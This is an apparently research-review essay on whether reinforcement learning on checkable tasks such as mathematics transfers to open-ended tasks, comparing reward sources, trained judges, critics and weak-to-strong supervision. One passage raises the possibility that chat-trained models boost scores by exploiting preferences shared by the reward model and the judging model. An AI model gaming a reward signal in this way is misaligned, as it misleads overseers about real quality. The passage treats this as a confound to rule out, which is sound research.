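Better answers and a change in the gap between producing and checking need separate evidence. Suppose training raises the average quality of a model's answers from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the answers it picks as its best stay at 75. The model now writes better answers, but the gap between its average answer and its picks has fallen from 15 points to 5.

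### Producing answers

RLVR on mathematics and training on human preferences usually differ in two ways at once. The prompts are different, and so is whatever supplies the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, varied the two separately. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and drew 5,000 prompts from each of three pools:

- **Mathematics:** competition problems from the training part of MATH.
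- **Web:** questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, each with a reference answer.
- **Chat:** open-ended requests without a reference answer, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

For mathematics and web prompts, the reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. The verifier, which was a program for mathematics and a small model for web questions, compared the final answer with the reference. The reward model scored the whole reply without seeing a reference answer, and chat prompts always used it. Every run used the same learning algorithm and went through its 5,000 prompts 15 times.

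The researchers tested mathematics on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and programming on HumanEval. For open-ended requests they used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a model judges each reply against one from an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figure is a win rate adjusted for length. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
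|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

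Chat training raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training with the verifier kept a small advantage on the hardest problems, averaging 14.3% on three years of the AIME competition, compared with 11.7% for chat training.

Scores on open-ended requests depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points to the AlpacaEval score when the prompts were mathematics problems, but 12.7 points when they were web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that replies to web questions have more room to differ in ways other than the final answer. With the reward model fixed, the score rose steadily as the prompts became more open-ended.

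Training on more checkable data didn't eliminate the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 230,000 web questions with the same kind of verifier, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, about the same as a model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

The order of training also mattered. When the model trained on chat first and then on mathematics with the verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. When mathematics came first, the model scored 83.2% on MATH500, the best of the 4-billion-parameter runs, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

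### How much of the improvement is transfer

Mathematics training raised the base model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, but some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish a reply. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's replies ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with the verifier.

Yin and colleagues found that the mathematics gains came mostly from better reasoning rather than better formatting. On MATH500, the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20%, while correctly reasoned answers in the wrong format were rare throughout. But they didn't include a run with an uninformative reward, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement depended on what the reward measured.

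A run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is more informative about open-ended quality because this model could already follow instructions. Mathematics training with the verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Chat training with the reward model raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. However, the Llama model gained 3.2 points on MATH500, compared with 8.2 for the Qwen model, so it had less mathematical improvement to transfer.

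Chat training could have raised scores on the open-ended tests by exploiting preferences that the reward model and the model judge share. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training still ranked above both kinds of verifier training, but its AlpacaEval lead over mathematics training shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0.

Chat training still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0% to 62.8% after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, so those two factors don't explain the result. The same pattern appeared with an 8-billion-parameter base model and with two smaller reward models. However, the reward models came from one family and were trained on the same preference data, and no people rated the replies.

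All of these scores are for single answers. The trained models never had to choose among their own replies, so the experiment measures how well they produce answers but not whether the gap between producing and checking widened or narrowed. In Song and colleagues' self-training runs on school mathematics, answers became more accurate while the gap fell almost to zero.

### Judging answers

To find out whether judging skill transfers, researchers would need to train a judge only on checkable tasks and test it on open-ended ones. Most work on trained judges and critics uses only checkable tasks or trains on both kinds.

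Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to the needed test of transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks in *J1*. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges that reason about two answers and pick the better one. About 5,000 of the training pairs combined a right and a wrong solution to a MATH problem. Another 17,000 came from chat requests, for which a model wrote the worse reply by altering the request and answering the altered version. Because the researchers knew which reply should win, they could reward the judges automatically, without collecting human preferences.

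They tested the judges on two parts of a benchmark called PPE. One contains 10,200 pairs of chatbot replies, each with a person's recorded preference. The other contains 12,700 pairs of answers to mathematics, science, programming and other checkable questions. The table shows how often each judge picked the preferred or correct answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Human preferences | Checkable answers |
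|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, before training | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| The same size after J1 training | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, before training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| The same size after J1 training | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.1% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The smaller judge improved by about 4 points on both checkable answers and human preferences. The larger one improved by 7.2 points on checkable answers but by only 0.4 points on human preferences, which could be due to chance. Its biggest gain, from 73.1% to 86.0%, was on MATH, whose problems were similar to ones in its training data. It also gained 6.4 points on a set of programming tasks, so its judging skill carried over to another kind of checkable task.

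The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shows much the same pattern. It learned from 800,000 chains of reasoning and had no special training as a judge. Compared with the same-size model without this training, it was 5.4 points better on checkable answers and 0.2 points better on preferences.

One possible explanation is that the preference scores had little room to rise. People disagree about which chatbot reply is better, and no judge in the comparison matched their recorded choices more than 68.3% of the time. If two people agreed on only 60% of pairs and their errors were independent, even a perfect judge would match one person's choice 72% of the time. A judge that scored 66% would then be close to that limit.

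Another explanation is that the judges learned to detect mistakes, and mistakes aren't the main thing people's preferences depend on. The chat pairs in the J1 training also contained a mistake, because the worse reply answered a different request. If this explanation is right, training on mathematics pairs alone would probably improve preference accuracy no more than this mixture did, though the experiment didn't test that.

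Whitehouse and colleagues report that their model, which they call a generalist judge, beats the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without a checkable answer. They base this on the chat and safety parts of another benchmark, RewardBench. On PPE's human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by 1.7 points.

Experiments on critics have mostly tested transfer between checkable tasks. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained critics on mathematics in two stages. In the first, a critic earned a reward when its verdict on an answer matched the answer key. In the second, it also earned a reward when the model that wrote the answer used the critique to produce a correct revision.

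With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both solver and critic, critiques and revisions raised accuracy on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4%. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems that the critic hadn't trained on, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, it rose only from 19.4% to 21.4%. Transfer was uneven even where an answer key existed, although the low accuracy on TheoremQA may mean that the model often couldn't use a good critique.

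Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics on programming and found that the critiques also helped a stronger model than the one used in training. This is encouraging for oversight, but the test again used programming tasks.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) tested whether learning to judge code also helps a model solve problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained partly on judging solutions scored 6.1 points higher on logic puzzles, which are also checkable, than it had before this training, and 4.0 points higher than a model trained only on writing code. However, training only on judging worked less well than training only on writing code.

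The experiment by Yin and colleagues also provides some evidence of transfer from open-ended judging to checkable tasks. Their reward model was trained on human preferences and had no access to the answer key. Using it as the reward on mathematics problems still raised the MATH500 score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.2 for the verifier. They suggest that a strong reward model learns some ability to recognise correct reasoning. It may have learned this from preferences about mathematical answers, so the result doesn't show that training a model to judge prose teaches it to judge mathematics.

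### The trend with model size

Song and colleagues found that the relative gap on school mathematics tends to rise with pre-training compute. To learn whether the gap on stories or advice rises in the same way, researchers would have to measure it on both kinds of task across a series of models, using the same selection method. None of the measurements described so far does this well enough to compare the trends.

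OpenAI's 2022 study comes closest, but its training data differed between summaries and synthetic problems. The changes with model size were also small or inconsistent. Motwani and colleagues measured the gap on fiction for only two model sizes.

Of the two untrained Llama judges, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 9.5 points higher than the 8-billion one on human preferences and 11.0 points higher on checkable answers. This is a hint that larger models improve at both kinds of judging by similar amounts, but it comes from only two models, from slightly different releases, and both judged answers written by other models. A larger model's own answers would also be better and perhaps harder to tell apart, which could cancel the improvement in judging.

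An earlier experiment at OpenAI is a reason not to assume that the trends match. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured how much of the difference between the two models survived the poor labels:

share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with true labels − weak model)

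Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 90% with true labels. If the strong model reaches 81% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered 70% of the difference.

Strong models recovered much less of the difference in reward modelling than in language tasks with known answers. Reward modelling required them to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. A developer who had tested only the language tasks would have greatly overestimated how well weak supervision worked for reward models.

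This experiment didn't measure a generation–verification gap, and its models are now old. It also can't isolate the cause of the difference in results, because the preference task differed from the others in other ways besides lacking an answer key. Still, the same method and model family worked well on one kind of task and poorly on the other, so a trend found in mathematics may not hold for advice.

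### The cost of a generalization barrier

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that AI training works best on tasks that are easy to verify. If so, progress on other tasks depends partly on how well that training transfers. *AI in 2025*, an annual review of the field, concludes that it "remains unclear even after two years of trying" whether training with a verifier helps on tasks without one.

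In the discussion below the review, its writer guessed that spillover was less than 10%, where 100% would mean that tasks without a verifier improved in full proportion to those with one. Jacob Pfau, a commenter, described the barrier by how many times more training examples a model needs when they come from outside the domain. He guessed 3 to 10 times as many for a checkable task and a similar open-ended one, such as training on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. He added that the multiplier wouldn't stay constant, because extra training brings diminishing returns.

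Neither guess came with an experiment, but the results of Yin and colleagues allow rough comparisons. One can estimate spillover by dividing the gain in an open-ended score from mathematics training with a verifier by the gain in that score from chat training with a reward model.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43% | 59% |
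| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17% | 6% |

Transfer appears considerable in the base models, but the result for the model that already followed instructions is much closer to the pessimistic guess. The Llama row is probably more relevant to developers who want to improve a finished assistant, though it covers only one small model.

With the same reward model, training on 1,000 chat prompts gave an AlpacaEval score of 34.8%, and training on 5,000 mathematics problems gave 34.3%. This gives an estimate of five for the multiplier, which is within Pfau's range. But the run with 1,000 prompts also had only a quarter as many training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of computation.

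When a verifier provides the reward, a multiplier on the number of training examples doesn't describe transfer to open-ended tasks well. General-Reasoner, trained on 230,000 questions, did no better on AlpacaEval than a model trained on 5,000. If scores level off like this, no realistic number of extra checkable examples will make up for the lack of a reward on open-ended tasks.

One commenter on *AI in 2025* suggested that training with verifiers teaches a model to write notes that don't confuse it later and to work in a sensible order, such as reading the documentation before writing code. The review's writer added backtracking from mistakes. These habits would help with many open-ended tasks without teaching the model which answers people find good. The writer accepted that they transfer, but said that people had hoped for much more the previous year.

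Another commenter pointed to Claude's progress at Pokémon games. According to the stream that shows it playing, its developer, Anthropic, had not trained it on them. Even if that is true, the example would show transfer to a checkable task rather than an open-ended one, because a program can check how far a player has got.

### Kinds of hard-to-verify task

If tasks are hard to verify for unrelated reasons, there may be no single barrier between checkable and open-ended tasks. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a question can have a definite answer that is still hard to check. For example, a reaction pathway either will or won't produce a certain substance, but finding out takes laboratory work.

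Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, separates tasks that take little effort to check, tasks that take a lot of effort to check, and tasks such as poetry where the standard is subjective. He excludes the subjective tasks from the verification problem. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, instead argues that checking takes little effort when the truth depends on human judgment and a lot when it depends on the outside world.

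Cunningham considers poetry easy to check, while Yang holds that there is nothing objective to check. *Writing-Zero* (2025) places creative writing at the far end of a spectrum that begins with mathematics and code. The disagreement is partly about what a check has to establish. One reader can say within a minute whether a poem is beautiful, but it may be impossible to establish that it is beautiful in a sense that other readers would have to accept.

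When checks are expensive but possible, an experimenter can measure the gap by paying for a small answer key. For example, a laboratory could test 100 proposed reactions, and the gap would then mean the same as it does in mathematics. For answers that are hard to check at first, such as forecasts, the experimenter can sometimes build the key by waiting a year for the outcomes.

When people disagree about the truth, spending more on judges can't settle the question. It gives a more precise estimate of each group's average opinion but doesn't bring the groups together. The gap between producing and checking answers therefore has to be defined relative to a group of readers, and it may be positive for one group and negative for another.

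Transfer to one kind of task may be weak evidence of transfer to another. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard consist of requests whose answers a judge can read and compare quickly. Improvement on them doesn't show that a model can choose a promising chemical reaction or a sound ten-year plan. Conversely, reasoning skills learned from mathematics might help with chemistry, where questions have factual answers, even if they don't help with poems.

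### Progress that a pass mark hides

Some tasks may look impossible to verify only because models are still bad at them. If every attempt at a research project is useless, a reviewer can't rank them. Once some attempts are partly right, the reviewer can rank them against a list of requirements and measure progress before any attempt fully succeeds.

Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same probability, independently of the others.

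| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Attempts that meet all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Someone who recorded only complete successes would see almost nothing for several generations of models and then a sudden jump, even though the number of requirements met had risen steadily. Researchers who call a task out of reach because no model has yet produced a usable answer could be missing this kind of progress.

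The gap depends partly on how much a model's attempts differ in quality, since even a perfect judge gains little by choosing among attempts that are all about equally bad. A small gap measured on today's models could grow just because their attempts start to differ more.

This argument works best for projects with a known result, such as reproducing a published experiment, because someone can write down the requirements in advance. It is weaker for original research, where nobody yet knows what a correct result would contain, and for fiction, where a story can meet more of a rubric's criteria without improving.
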